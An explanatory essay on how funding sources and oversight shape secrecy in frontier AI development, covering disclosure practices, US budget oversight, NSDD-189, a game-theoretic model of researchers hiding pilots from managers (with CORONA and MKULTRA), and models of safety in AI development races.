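# How funding and oversight shape secrecy in advanced AI development

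## Who pays for advanced AI, and what developers can keep secret

Frontier developers are organisations that train AI systems at or near the highest capability reached so far. The best-known American ones include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. By August 2025, a single training run was approaching a cost of $1 billion, according to the essay *The Hidden AI Frontier* (Delaney and Acharya, 2025). The money comes from research grant agencies, defence and intelligence departments, investors and customers. Each of them asks to see some of what it has paid for, and either lets the developer keep the rest secret or requires it to.

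Secrecy is fairly new to the field. Albergotti (2024) recounts in *Tech companies go dark about AI advances. That's a problem for innovation* that for about a decade, technology companies lured academics out of universities partly by promising that they could keep publishing. Google's researchers published the transformer, the architecture behind today's large language models, and OpenAI built its GPT models on it. OpenAI's launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 then set off a commercial race. By early 2024, the leading firms were asking staff to keep their results quiet and, in some cases, to stop publishing papers.

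### Existence, capabilities, methods

A developer may keep secret that a system exists, what it can do, or how the developer made it. In practice, developers disclose some of these and withhold others. In 2025 OpenAI disclosed that an unreleased model had reached gold-medal level in the world's most prestigious mathematics competition, months before it planned to release the model. Outsiders knew the model existed and knew of one thing it could do, but they could not test it for anything else. People could use and measure the released versions of Gemini, Google's family of models, but according to Albergotti, Google shared little about how the most advanced ones worked. Anthropic said it would publish all its safety research, but it withheld findings about capabilities for competitive reasons.

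Disclosing a model is also different from letting people use it. Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model for its own work, whether or not outsiders can also use it. In a restricted release, the developer gives the model to chosen customers, partners or agencies but not to the public. The release gap is the difference, in time or capability, between a developer's best internal model and the best one the public can use. A developer can announce this gap or never mention it.

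External secrecy keeps information from rivals, foreign states and the public, while internal secrecy keeps it from colleagues, managers or overseers who are formally responsible for the work. A research team might hide a result from its own director, for example, or an agency might hide a project from the legislators who fund it. Keeping information from regulators or funders is internal secrecy if a law or contract makes them responsible for the work, and external secrecy otherwise.

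A developer that keeps its models hidden from overseers may still fail to protect them from outsiders. Delaney and Acharya say that policymakers and outside auditors cannot see the dangers that internal models may pose. They also report that in July 2025 a staffer at the Department of Government Efficiency, a federal cost-cutting body, accidentally leaked access to at least 52 internal models belonging to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Strangers could have gained access to models that no overseer had examined. Delaney and Acharya want more disclosure to the government and better protection against thieves and competitors.

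### What each payer asks to see

Research grants carry the strongest expectation of openness. In the United States, the National Science Foundation (NSF) is the largest federal funder of university research in computer science. Applicants explain their planned work in a proposal, which other scientists judge. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research Security Policies* (2025) describes a government-wide policy under which agencies are to require that funded papers and their supporting data become public without an embargo. Agencies also ask about the researchers, chiefly to find ties to foreign governments.

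None of this applies to research that is never written up, so a grantee who withholds a promising result has no paper to make public. Competition for grants is also stiff enough to make applicants think about what they tell reviewers. NSF funds about 18% of competitive proposals and estimates that the share would fall to 7% under the president's 2027 budget request, according to *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a House Science Committee hearing briefing. Scientists are also no longer the only people judging proposals, because an August 2025 executive order requires senior political appointees to review discretionary awards. The White House has proposed wider political review, but Congress's stopgap funding law blocks it for now, according to *The Topline* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Steptoe.

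A defence or intelligence agency usually sees more of the work it funds than any other payer would, and shares less of it with outsiders. It writes the specification, tests what the contractor delivers, and can classify the results, which bars the contractor from publishing them. But the Defense Department also funds basic and applied research at universities, and it affirmed in a memorandum to the military departments that the results should stay open. *DOD Reaffirms that Fundamental Research Results Should be Unrestricted*, from the Association of American Universities (AAU), reproduces the text. However, AAU notes that the defence authorisation act for 2025 bars the department from funding universities that do such research with foreign entities on an official list. Export controls and similar restrictions become more likely once a project moves from research towards a product.

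Investors mostly ask about money. Publicly traded companies publish results every quarter, and the large technology firms also forecast their spending. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, collected what Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft told investors in October 2026 about capital spending, cash flow, and future purchase commitments, which at Google alone came to $924 billion. He also counted mentions of superintelligence and found none from Amazon or Google. Meta did disclose details about its Muse model, but they were details that bear on profit. It told investors that the model takes a great deal of computing to run and that it expected to improve the model's cost efficiency more than tenfold within a year.

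Shareholders sell quickly when results disappoint. Shares in Alphabet, Google's parent, fell almost 13% in a day after its results, as Chittum (2026) reported in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*. This pressure gives a company little reason to explain how its models work, and rivals can read whatever it tells shareholders. Investors in an unlisted company can negotiate private briefings, which the public doesn't see. To sell shares to the public, the company must file a prospectus describing its business, finances and risks. Anthropic published one in the last week of October 2026, according to Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026).

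Customers want to know what a system can do and what it costs, and they find out by using it. Selling a system therefore reveals that it exists and much of what it can do, including to competitors, who can buy it too. The developer can still keep its methods secret. When Albergotti asked the chief executive of a major AI company whether the firm planned to publish papers on its discoveries, the executive looked at him as if he were mad.

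Developers can also forgo revenue by keeping a model for their own use. Delaney and Acharya argue that once a model can do the work of engineers and researchers, its developer has a strong incentive not to sell it, because competitors would get the same help. In 2025 this argument rested mostly on reasoning about competition. Their example was "Gemini for Google", a coding assistant that Google trained on its proprietary data and reserved for its own engineers.

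### How a legislature oversees spending

When a government funds AI development, someone also has to oversee the government. In the United States, Congress does this in stages. An authorisation act sets up a programme and may recommend a sum for it. Only an appropriation, which permits spending a stated sum on a stated purpose, supplies the money.

The amount Congress authorises for an agency can differ greatly from the agency's actual budget. For fiscal year 2027, which began in October 2026, Congress had authorised $18.9 billion for NSF, but the president requested $4.0 billion. House appropriators backed a cut of 20%, and Senate appropriators proposed a modest increase, as McKenzie (2026) reported in *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed*. In late November 2026, neither chamber's plan had become law. A stopgap held government spending largely at the previous year's levels until 11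 December, according to *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Akin.

Congress can also provide money through reconciliation, a budget procedure that needs only a simple majority in the Senate and lies outside the annual appropriations process. The appropriations committees, which review agency budgets each year, have less control over this money. The Senate's defence bill for 2027 would move $69 billion from reconciliation into the ordinary defence budget, a change Akin attributes to appropriators' concerns about funding through reconciliation.

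The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress, checks afterwards whether agencies followed the law when they spent money or declined to spend it. Its findings do not always settle the matter. Days before fiscal year 2026 ended, President Trump proposed cancelling $810 million that Congress had appropriated. The permission to spend it would expire before Congress could act. GAO concluded that the law does not let a president withhold money past that date without Congress's approval. The White House rejects this reading, according to Steptoe. In an earlier case, the Supreme Court let a $4.9 billion cancellation proceed without ruling on whether the practice is lawful.

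Secret programmes go through much the same stages, but fewer people are involved. Congress funds them through a classified annex, the part of a budget or spending law that only cleared legislators and staff may read. These readers can see the sums and purposes but cannot discuss them in public or with experts who lack a clearance. Special access programmes restrict access more tightly than ordinary secret programmes do. For the most sensitive of these, the defence secretary can waive the usual report to Congress and tell only the chair and senior minority member of each defence committee.

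Unvouchered funds make public spending harder to audit. Ordinary public spending produces a voucher, which records what a payment was for and which an auditor can check. Under the Central Intelligence Agency Act of 1949, the agency's director can account for confidential spending with only a signed certificate. A legislator may then know the total but be unable to learn from the accounts what the money bought.

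### The 1985 rule on open research

In the early 1980s, American officials feared that the Soviet Union was using American science to build weapons. According to Physics Today, the government used export rules and an amendment to the Atomic Energy Act to keep dozens of unclassified papers out of conferences that foreigners attended, and several scientific societies protested. A National Academy of Sciences study led by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, had found that technology was reaching the Soviet Union, but that universities and open publication contributed little to this.

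President Ronald Reagan issued National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information*, in 1985. It covers federally funded "fundamental research" at colleges, universities and laboratories, defined as basic and applied research whose results "ordinarily are published and shared broadly within the scientific community". These results are to remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security requires control, the agency must classify the work. It must consider classification before making an award and periodically review its grants for the same purpose. Unless a statute allows it, an agency may not restrict unclassified research in other ways, such as by quietly asking researchers to leave a paper out of a conference.

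The directive had weaknesses from the start. Physics Today called the periodic review a loophole because work that began as open could become classified halfway through. The exception for statutes also lets Congress add its own restrictions.

The rule still stands, though its limits are less clear. JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, found in 2019 that officials had reaffirmed the rule in 2001 and 2010 and that it remained a cornerstone of fundamental research. COGR, an association of research institutions, quotes this finding in its training slides. In 2024, JASON's *Safeguarding the Research Enterprise* concluded that the rule's principles remained valid, and in May 2025 the Congressional Research Service wrote that they "largely govern" federal research policy. The newer security rules apply to people and institutions. The House Science Committee's July 2026 summary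 lists training, certifications and bans on certain foreign recruitment schemes.

Reagan's directive recognised only open work and classified work. Since 2010, however, agencies have also used the label "controlled unclassified information" for material that is not classified but that they still want to protect. The National Academies observe that this has blurred the line for fundamental research.

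For AI, what NSDD-189 covers matters more than whether it remains in force. The directive excludes proprietary research and industrial development by definition, so it does not apply to research that a company funds itself. Even at universities, it does not require grantees to publish. It only bars agencies from stopping them unless the work is classified.

### How large the private side is

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft planned $720–740 billion in capital spending for 2026, according to Fitzgerald's tally of their October forecasts. That is more than eighty times the National Science Foundation's budget for the same fiscal year, which was $8.75 billion for all the sciences it supports.

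The comparison is rough because most of the corporate money buys data centres, chips and other equipment rather than research, and some of Amazon's has nothing to do with computing. The American government also has plenty of money; the Senate's defence bill alone comes to $1.072 trillion. But the part of the system where openness is the rule is tiny compared with the part where developers can choose whether to be open. Academics felt the effects early, and in 2024 a manager at Stanford's institute for AI told Albergotti that researchers there often lacked the computing power they needed for their doctoral theses.

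### What the evidence has to settle

More public funding might make AI development more open, but a correlation between the two is weak evidence of this. Grants tend to go to work that people already expected to publish, so researchers would need to separate the effect of the funding from the choice of project.

It is also hard to tell whether inspecting budgets reduces secrecy or moves it elsewhere. An overseer who finds fewer secrets may have deterred developers from keeping them, or may have driven developers to move them to a classified annex, a private contractor or a researcher's own files.

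A company that needs revenue has to offer customers something, but it can sell last year's model and keep this year's for itself. This leaves open how far the need for income forces companies to release their models, and which ones.

The funding and oversight of an advanced AI system affect who gains control of it. A defence ministry that secretly pays for the system, a board that answers to shareholders, and a research team whose work its managers cannot understand would each hold a different kind of power over it. Information about the system could be disclosed to one of them without being disclosed to anyone else.

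## A model of why researchers hide work from those who fund it

Research on organisations generally links innovation to openness, because staff who share ideas can combine and correct them. Yet some intelligence and defence agencies that discourage sharing have produced satellites, autonomous robots and new kinds of battery. In *Secret Innovation*, the political scientists Joseph and Poznansky (2024) argue that secrecy helps these agencies innovate at one stage, when an idea is untested and the manager who approved a test would take the blame for it.

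Joseph and Poznansky make the argument with game theory, assigning costs and benefits to two people and working out what each would do when anticipating the other's choices. Economists call this a principal–agent model, in which a principal (the manager) relies on an agent (the researcher) whose actions he may not see. In most such models, the agent hides things because she wants something the principal doesn't, and the principal would watch her constantly if watching were free. In Joseph and Poznansky's model, the researcher hides work even though she and the manager want the same thing, and the manager chooses not to watch even when watching would cost him nothing.

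### The researcher, the manager and the pilot

The researcher starts with an idea. She can drop it, ask the manager to approve a pilot study, or run the pilot without telling him. In an open institution, she doesn't have the third option. Only the manager can deploy the result. He normally decides after a pilot, but he may deploy without one.

Neither the researcher nor the funder knows the idea's true effect, which could be good or bad. They share an estimate of it, with an average of e₀. A pilot improves the idea by θ, which may be zero, and gives an imperfect reading of the true effect.

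The pilot costs k and deployment costs c. Whoever authorises a step bears its full cost, and the other person bears a share x of that cost, between 0 and 1. If the manager approves the pilot, he bears k and the researcher bears kx. These amounts are reversed if she runs it secretly. Deployment is always the manager's decision, so he bears c and she bears cx. Both receive the full benefit of a successful project, because both want their agency to succeed.

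The harms are mainly political. A pilot might waste public money or use human subjects without their consent, and a deployed weapon might provoke a rival state. Each player weighs the chance of prosecution, dismissal or disgrace, and perhaps a bad conscience. The share x is low wherever people forgive a manager for not knowing what his staff did. Joseph and Poznansky argue that this is true of national security agencies, because staff there are supposed to keep secrets even from one another. They cite President Reagan, who escaped some of the worst consequences of the Iran-Contra affair by claiming subordinates had acted without his knowledge.

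### When an open institution refuses and a secret one goes ahead

Let λ be the chance, judged beforehand, that the pilot's results will be good enough for the manager to deploy. Let e₁ be the benefit the players expect in that case. If both have the same k and c, a manager who approves the pilot expects:

λ(e₁ + θ − c) − k

He refuses if this is below zero. A researcher who runs the pilot secretly expects:

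λ(e₁ + θ − cx) − k

She goes ahead if this is above zero. The only difference is that her deployment cost is multiplied by x. As long as x is below 1 and deployment costs something, there is a range of projects that he would refuse and she would pursue:

k / (e₁ + θ − cx) < λ < k / (e₁ + θ − c)

If the two people's costs differ, the researcher's costs go on the left of this expression and the manager's on the right.

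For example, let k = 1 and c = 4 for both players, and let x = 0.25. The pilot doesn't improve the idea, so θ = 0. The pilot has a 0.3 chance of success, and if it succeeds, the expected benefit is 6. If it fails, the idea is worth nothing and the manager drops it.

| What happens | Manager expects | Researcher expects |
|---|---|---|
| Manager authorises the pilot | 0.3(6 − 4) − 1 = −0.4 | 0.3(6 − 1) − 0.25 = 1.25 |
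| Researcher runs it secretly | 0.3(6 − 4) − 0.25 = 0.35 | 0.3(6 − 1) − 1 = 0.5 |
| Nobody runs it | 0 | 0 |

The manager refuses an open request because he would expect to lose 0.4 if he approved it. The researcher expects to gain 0.5 by going ahead secretly, so she does. Her decision also gives the manager an expected gain of 0.35, provided he doesn't know about it.

The manager and the researcher have the same costs, beliefs and hopes for the project, and if they swapped jobs, each would behave as the other did. They differ only in which decisions they answer for. A manager who approves the pilot will also have to answer for the deployment, whereas the researcher can take the blame for the pilot and leave the manager most of the blame for what follows. Joseph and Poznansky call this cost passing.

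The researcher's and the manager's expected payoffs add up to 0.85 whether the pilot is open or hidden. Secrecy only moves 0.75 of the research cost from him to her. If she could give him half a unit of her 1.25, he would approve the pilot openly. Civil servants usually can't pay their managers for consent, so she hides the work and takes on that cost herself. The model counts harm to the subjects of an experiment only if it might rebound on the researcher or the manager, so a project can be worthwhile for both of them even if it is terrible for the public.

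Joseph and Poznansky also have to rule out a manager who would deploy the idea without a pilot. Their condition 1 is printed as e₀ < k, but the k appears to be a slip for c. A manager who skips the pilot pays c rather than k, so he holds back only if e₀ < c, and the proof in the paper's appendix makes that comparison. In the example, e₀ is 0.3 × 6 = 1.8, and deploying untested would bring 1.8 − 4 = −2.2. No manager would do that, yet the example fails the printed condition because e₀ is greater than k, which is 1.

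The error matters little when k is smaller than c, because the printed condition is then only too strict. When k is larger than c, the printed condition includes some projects that an open institution would have deployed untested, so it is wrong to claim that secrecy made them possible. Many technologies, such as satellites, can't be deployed without first being developed, so this problem doesn't arise for them.

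### Which ideas researchers hide

Joseph and Poznansky describe two sorts of idea that need secrecy. One is an idea people know very little about. The manager's average expectation is close to zero, so he won't accept even modest political damage to test it. The researcher will run a hidden pilot, because the possible outcomes vary widely and a surprising result could change the manager's mind. If the idea in the example were instead certain to be worth 1.8, its average value would be the same, but no pilot could raise the estimate to the 4 that would justify deployment, so the researcher would drop it.

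The other kind of project looks promising from the start, but the research would disgrace whoever approved it. The manager would gladly deploy good results if someone else had already taken responsibility for the research.

If the model is right, managers will reject a larger share of ideas after secret pilots than after open ones, because most of the secret ones were long shots. The few secret ideas that survive should include more radical inventions, because a manager who began as a sceptic needs very strong results to change his mind, while one who approved an open pilot was already partly persuaded.

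### Why the manager does not look

Joseph and Poznansky then let the manager find out exactly what the researcher is doing at no cost. They also let the cost of research vary, and only the researcher knows how controversial a given pilot would be. If the manager looks and finds a hidden pilot, he can stop it and bear no cost, or let it continue and bear all of k.

In the example, if he inspects the pilot, he must either stop it, for a payoff of 0, or take responsibility for it, for a payoff of −0.4, so he would stop it. If he doesn't inspect it, his expected payoff is 0.35. He would therefore rather not inspect, even though the inspection is free, because it would oblige him to end a project he hopes will succeed.

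The manager can make this choice without knowing k. If the other numbers stay the same, the researcher asks openly when the pilot costs less than 0.6, hides it when it costs between 0.6 and 1.5, and gives it up when it costs more. A manager who has received no request therefore knows that a hidden pilot would cost him at most a quarter of 1.5, or 0.375, which is less than the 0.6 he expects to gain from the results. He does better by leaving her alone, even if he is sure that she is hiding something he would have refused.

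The model's weak point is its assumption that people punish an ignorant manager much less than an informed one, even when he could have found out without any effort. A legislature can change that by holding managers responsible for what they fail to discover, which raises x. In the example, the manager would start to look once x rose above 0.6. The researcher would expect this and drop the pilot, so the change would end the research along with the secrecy. She wouldn't ask openly instead, because x doesn't affect the manager's answer to an open request.

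In another extension, Congress chooses x, and it may keep x low because legislators want the inventions as much as the manager does, or because they fear that more reporting inside an agency would help foreign spies learn its secrets. The second reason wouldn't apply to, say, an education department.

Budget scrutiny can also raise k if auditors treat every failed experiment as waste. When k is 0.5, the manager approves the pilot openly, but when it is 1, the researcher hides the pilot, and above 1.5 she abandons it. Stricter auditing can therefore increase or reduce internal secrecy, depending largely on whether auditors punish managers for research that fails or for not supervising it.

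### Honest reports and quiet briefings

A manager who stays ignorant of the pilot has to take the researcher's word for its results. The researcher has some reason to exaggerate them, because she pays only a quarter of the deployment cost. Suppose a disappointing pilot showed that the idea was worth 2. Deploying it would bring her 2 − 1 = 1 but the manager 2 − 4 = −2.

Joseph and Poznansky show that she will always report honestly if her own sensitivity to deployment costs is c/x, which is 16 in the example. A quarter of 16 is 4, so she wants to deploy exactly when he does. But she is also harder to recruit, because she now expects 0.3(6 − 4) = 0.6 before research costs and so runs the pilot only if her own k is below 0.6. The manager needs somebody who cares a great deal about the national interest and very little about the ethics or politics of the research. Joseph and Poznansky call such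 people "unscrupulous patriots", and they predict that one who finds that her project is failing will end it herself.

This qualifies the paper's claim that research can be hidden even when preferences don't differ. A manager and a researcher with identical costs can still end up with a hidden pilot, but the manager can't count on her to report every possible result honestly. To guarantee that, he has to choose a researcher whose costs differ from his. The paper also allows for partial trust, in which he accepts that she may occasionally exaggerate because the results that would tempt her to do so are unlikely.

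The researcher might also tell the manager informally, leaving no record. The manager's exposure then rises above x but stays below what it would be if he had signed a memo. In the example, he would accept up to 0.6 of the research cost before refusing. If she briefed him up to that point, she would expect 0.85 instead of 0.5, so she would rather brief him than keep him ignorant.

Joseph and Poznansky find that researchers stay completely silent when the manager's costs are high. In the example, with the other numbers unchanged, the manager's own k would have to exceed 2.4 for this to happen. But at that level the hidden pilot leaves him worse off even if he knows nothing about it, so he would look if he could. Together, the two extensions weaken the case for deliberate ignorance, because when the manager gains from not knowing, the researcher usually gains from giving him a hint. The manager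 stays fully ignorant only if even the vaguest hint would sharply increase his share of the blame, or if informal briefings are impossible, as in the main model.

### CORONA

The paper's more flattering case is CORONA, the first American reconnaissance satellite. In the 1950s, Air Force officers under Major General Bernard Schriever were planning a satellite called WS-117L. Donald Quarles, the secretary of the Air Force, barred them from building even a mock-up without his approval. The project was classified, but Congress received its details, so Joseph and Poznansky treat the Air Force as an open institution in the relevant sense.

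Quarles refused to approve serious development because no satellite had ever orbited and he preferred proven technology. President Eisenhower was promoting the peaceful use of space and wanted to cut inessential defence spending. Approving a spy satellite could have made Quarles look disloyal as well as wasteful. Colonel Frederic Oder, one of Schriever's officers, then devised a plan called Second Story. The Air Force would announce that it was cancelling WS-117L in favour of a scientific satellite, and the CIA would secretly restart the project. The CIA's director could spend money without vouchers, which made it harder for Congress to interfere.

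The first half of this fits the model well, since Quarles faced low political costs and deep uncertainty, and he said no. The second half fits less well. In the model, a hidden pilot produces evidence that persuades the manager, but Joseph and Poznansky describe no such pilot for CORONA. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, which proved that satellites could work and made Americans want them more. The declassified history of CORONA on the website of the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO) follows its account of Second Story with a section called "Sputnik-I Breaks the Impasse". The idea of a separate satellite that would return its film to Earth was approved after Sputnik, but Dienesch (2016), in *Eyeing the Red Storm*, traces it to early 1956 and finds it ready for serious consideration on the eve of the launch.

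Joseph and Poznansky acknowledge that Sputnik changed officials' thinking, and they set aside the period after it as effectively a separate case. But Eisenhower approved CORONA during that later period, apparently in a handwritten note on the back of an envelope. His approval also means that the most senior manager knew about the project. It was kept secret mostly from people outside the small circle around it.

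The CORONA satellites justified the risk. They took some 800,000 pictures between 1960 and 1972, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Corona Comes in From the Cold*.

A third case, the U-2 spy plane, appears only in the paper's online supplement but follows the model more closely. The Air Force considered four designs for a high-flying reconnaissance aircraft and chose the two most like existing planes. It rejected Lockheed's, which had a single engine and no conventional landing gear. A panel of scientists advising Eisenhower studied the rejected design in secret, usually in meetings of fewer than ten people. They took it to the president once they believed it would work, and he approved it. Here a secret group did test an idea that an open institution had rejected, although the president had set up the panel himself.

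### MKULTRA

In the early 1950s, CIA officials believed that the Soviet Union and China had learned to control people's minds. Allen Dulles, the agency's director, authorised a research programme called MKULTRA in April 1953 and put a chemist, Sidney Gottlieb, in charge. Dulles exempted the programme's first $300,000 from financial controls. Gottlieb's staff later gave LSD to people who did not know they were in an experiment, including men whom sex workers had lured to a CIA safe house in San Francisco.

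Joseph and Poznansky see Gottlieb as the researcher, and Dulles and his subordinate Richard Helms as the managers. The CIA picked Gottlieb although he had no background in intelligence, and Joseph and Poznansky say his superiors valued his patriotism and flexible ethics. He kept the worst details from them, and Dulles passed up chances to ask. When victims' families sued years later, the case against Gottlieb could proceed, but Helms escaped because nobody alleged he was directly involved in the drugging. Near the end, Gottlieb concluded that the drugs were too unpredictable to be useful, as one would expect of an unscrupulous patriot, though it took him nearly a decade.

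Other evidence suggests the managers knew more than the model requires. According to the U.S. Senate's *Human Drug Testing by the CIA* (1977), Dulles approved the MKULTRA activities after a personal review that included a briefing, though the briefing may have left out the unwitting subjects. Helms is harder to explain with the model. Joseph and Poznansky note that in 1953 he asked to be told in advance whenever staff intended to use LSD, and that in 1963 he argued for testing it on unwitting people. They answer that the theory also works when there are several layers of management and someone in the middle knows part of the story. Their own extension on informal briefings, in which managers know a good deal but leave little trace of it, may fit better.

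The model also predicts that managers who see the controversial part of a project will shut that part down. The death of Frank Olson, an Army scientist, tests this. In 1953 Gottlieb's staff put LSD in Olson's drink, and ten days later he fell from a hotel window. The National Security Archive (2024), a research institute that publishes declassified documents, describes a CIA memo from soon afterwards reporting that the head of Gottlieb's department had locked up the LSD at headquarters and was halting any tests. That fits the prediction, but Dulles only wrote Gottlieb a critical letter, and the CIA went on giving LSD to unwitting people for years. It reconsidered the practice after its inspector general reported on the programme in 1963. By then senior managers had known about at least one fatal case for a decade without ending the tests.

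Gottlieb and Helms destroyed most of the records, so we can't tell from those that survive how much each person knew. Joseph and Poznansky write that Gottlieb did this once Congress had asked to review the files, and they take it as a sign that secrecy had protected the experiments. The National Security Archive dates the destruction to 1973, before the newspaper investigation at the end of 1974 that set off the official inquiries. In any case, Helms was the manager, and he gave the order. The destruction is evidence that the two men wanted to hide the programme from outsiders, but not that Gottlieb was hiding it from Helms.

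### What two chosen cases can prove

Joseph and Poznansky fairly describe their two cases as illustrations of their theory, since they chose both knowing how each had turned out. CORONA has the rare advantage that an open institution considered the idea first and refused it. But their most distinctive predictions are about proportions, such as how often managers reject ideas after secret pilots, and two cases can't test a proportion. Testing these predictions would require a large set of projects, including obscure failures.

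Motives are also hard to establish. Gottlieb never explained why he kept details from his superiors. He may have expected them to refuse, or he may have been following the CIA's ordinary habit of telling people only what they needed to know.

The theory also fits almost any secret government programme, because it requires only that people at some level of the hierarchy know about the work and people at another level don't. The split can be between a scientist and her supervisor, an agency and the president, or the president and Congress. Finding such a split is therefore weak support for the theory. Evidence that someone who didn't know could easily have looked, and chose not to, would be much stronger.

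### Testing the predictions in an AI laboratory

The model is about public agencies, and Joseph and Poznansky note that firms weigh mainly the financial liabilities of a project. This limits how far the model applies to AI companies. If a researcher secretly uses a million dollars' worth of computing, her manager is less to blame if he didn't know, but the company still has to pay for it. Companies can also pay managers to accept risk, which the civil service usually can't do. A bonus or shares might persuade a manager to approve a pilot that he would otherwise refuse.

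Cost passing should matter more where the feared harm is a scandal, a lawsuit or a dismissal, as with a small experiment that uses data the company may have no right to use. The experiment also has to be cheap enough to hide, which rules out the largest training runs. The model contains no rival firms, so it can't explain what a company keeps from its competitors.

Within those limits, an AI laboratory would be a better place to test the model than the CIA's archives. Computing clusters usually record who ran which job and when. An auditor with access to those records could identify experiments that began before anyone approved them, and check whether managers later rejected them more often than experiments approved in advance. This would need care, because researchers run many small tests that no manager would expect to approve.

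The auditor could also see whether managers opened the records. Researchers sometimes hide work for ordinary reasons, such as avoiding paperwork or keeping colleagues from taking the credit, and in those cases a manager has no reason to avoid the records. If managers checked routine projects but not the most controversial ones, that would be hard to explain without something like Joseph and Poznansky's mechanism. Under their model, a manager who learned the details would also promptly stop the work.

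A change in the rules would be the cleanest test of this model. Suppose a company announced that it would hold managers responsible for their staff's unapproved experiments, even those they hadn't known about. If the model is right, hidden pilots should become rarer, and open requests to do the same kind of work should not increase. If requests did increase, researchers had probably been hiding work to avoid the approval process rather than because they expected a refusal.

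## Models of when rival developers reveal their progress

Companies hide results from rivals to stop them from copying the work or speeding up their own, whereas a researcher who hides a pilot from her manager is trying to avoid a refusal. Companies also have reasons to reveal their progress, and economists had described the main ones long before language models were sold commercially.

### Why anyone discloses an idea

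Kenneth Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, pointed out a problem with selling ideas. A buyer cannot judge what an idea is worth until the inventor has explained enough of it, but by then the buyer already has the idea and does not need to pay for it. Economists now call this Arrow's paradox.

A patent avoids the paradox by letting the inventor describe the invention and still stop others from using it. An AI developer can often avoid it without a patent, because customers can try a model and pay for its answers without learning how it was made. The paradox still applies when the method itself is for sale, as when a start-up with an unpublished training technique approaches an investor who also backs its competitors.

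Partha Dasgupta and Paul David argued in *Toward a New Economics of Science* (1994) that academic science and proprietary research differ in what they reward, though they may use the same methods and even the same people. An academic scientist gets credit for being the first to publish a result, so she has to disclose it to claim the credit. A company profits from being the only one able to use a result, so it patents the result or keeps it secret.

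Rewarding the first to publish also helps funders, who can't easily see how hard a scientist is working but can see who published first. Scientists racing for the same result still keep their work secret until they are ready to publish, and even then they may leave out the practical know-how that others would need to repeat it.

### A race in which each team moves once

Arrow, Dasgupta and David explain what a developer gains or loses by disclosing a result, but they don't consider how rivals change their behaviour when they learn how far ahead or behind they are. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, models these changes. In its model, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI, and each can go faster by taking less care.

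Each team has a skill level c, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and μ. It chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1, and the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. When e is 1, a team considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster. When μ is small, skill varies so little that a careless team can easily beat a more skilled one.

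Suppose first that nobody knows anyone's skill, including their own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ. Each extra victory is worth se more to it than losing to an equally careful rival. But the cut also makes its AI more dangerous in the cases where it would have won anyway, which are one in n when there are n teams. The gain and the loss balance at

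s = μ / (ne)

or at full safety, if this comes to more than 1.

If each team knows its own skill but nobody else's, it chooses

s = c / (1 + (n − 1)e)

again up to a maximum of 1. Weak teams cut more corners because they know they are weak.

If everyone's skill is public, only the gap Δ between the best two teams matters. To overtake a leader with safety s, the second team has to drop to s − Δ. It would rather lose and receive (1 − e)s, as long as es is no more than Δ. The leader can therefore afford a safety level of

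s = Δ / e

or 1, if that is lower.

In an example with two teams, the skills are 0.9 and 0.6, and μ and e are both 1. If neither team knows either skill, both choose a safety level of 0.5, so the risk of disaster is 50%. If each team knows only its own skill, the better team chooses 0.45 and wins, with a risk of 55%. If both skills are public, the better team chooses only 0.3, and the risk is 70%.

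Averaged over all the skills that two teams might have, the risk of disaster is as follows.

| Range of skill (μ) | Enmity (e) | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own skill | All skills are public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

The abstract of *Racing to the precipice* calls it surprising that information increases the risk. Ignorance is safest in all three rows, but in the last row, teams that know only their own skill are in more danger than teams that know everything. The 42% in that row depends on the teams settling on the safest of several equilibria. In the riskiest, the leader's safety level is only Δ, and the average risk is 67%.

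Adding teams lowers safety. With five teams that know nothing, and μ and e still at 1, each chooses a safety level of only 0.2.

These results depend heavily on the assumption that each team chooses once, at the same time as the others. A team that learns its rival is close can only respond by taking more risks. It can't offer to slow down if the rival does, or threaten to speed up if the rival doesn't.

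### When knowing about a rival makes a race safer

Public information is dangerous in this model mainly because it often reveals a close race. If the weaker team in the example had a skill of 0.3 instead of 0.6, the leader could adopt a safety level of 0.6, and the risk would be 40%, which is lower than if both teams knew nothing. With μ and e at 1, public information lowers the risk whenever the gap between the teams is more than half the range of skill. Only a quarter of random pairs have a gap that large, so on average public information raises the risk.

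Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager (2024) studied both effects in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. They compared the same three states of knowledge, but in their model a small lead raises the chance of winning without guaranteeing it. They call a race more decisive when a small lead raises that chance more, and they found that decisive races are usually more dangerous. Revealing capabilities raises the risk if the rivals turn out to be close and lowers it if they turn out to be far apart, because in that case neither has much to gain from cutting corners.

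The danger of disclosure therefore depends on how close the developers are and how much a lead is worth. Publishing test scores is most dangerous when two developers have nearly equal models and the first to launch takes most of the customers. If customers switch easily to whichever model is best that month, a small lead is worth less, and a developer would take less risk to get one.

Both papers set what the teams know by assumption, so no team chooses whether to reveal its own capability. A developer far ahead would probably want to show its lead, since a discouraged rival is less of a threat. But if only clear leaders did this, rivals could take a developer's silence to mean that the race was close, and secrecy would lose much of its calming effect.

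### Openness now and openness near the finish

Developers can also share methods, which changes both what their rivals know and how capable they are. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Nick Bostrom, who helped build the 2013 model, expected the short-run effects of openness to be mostly good, because more people can use existing technology and build on it.

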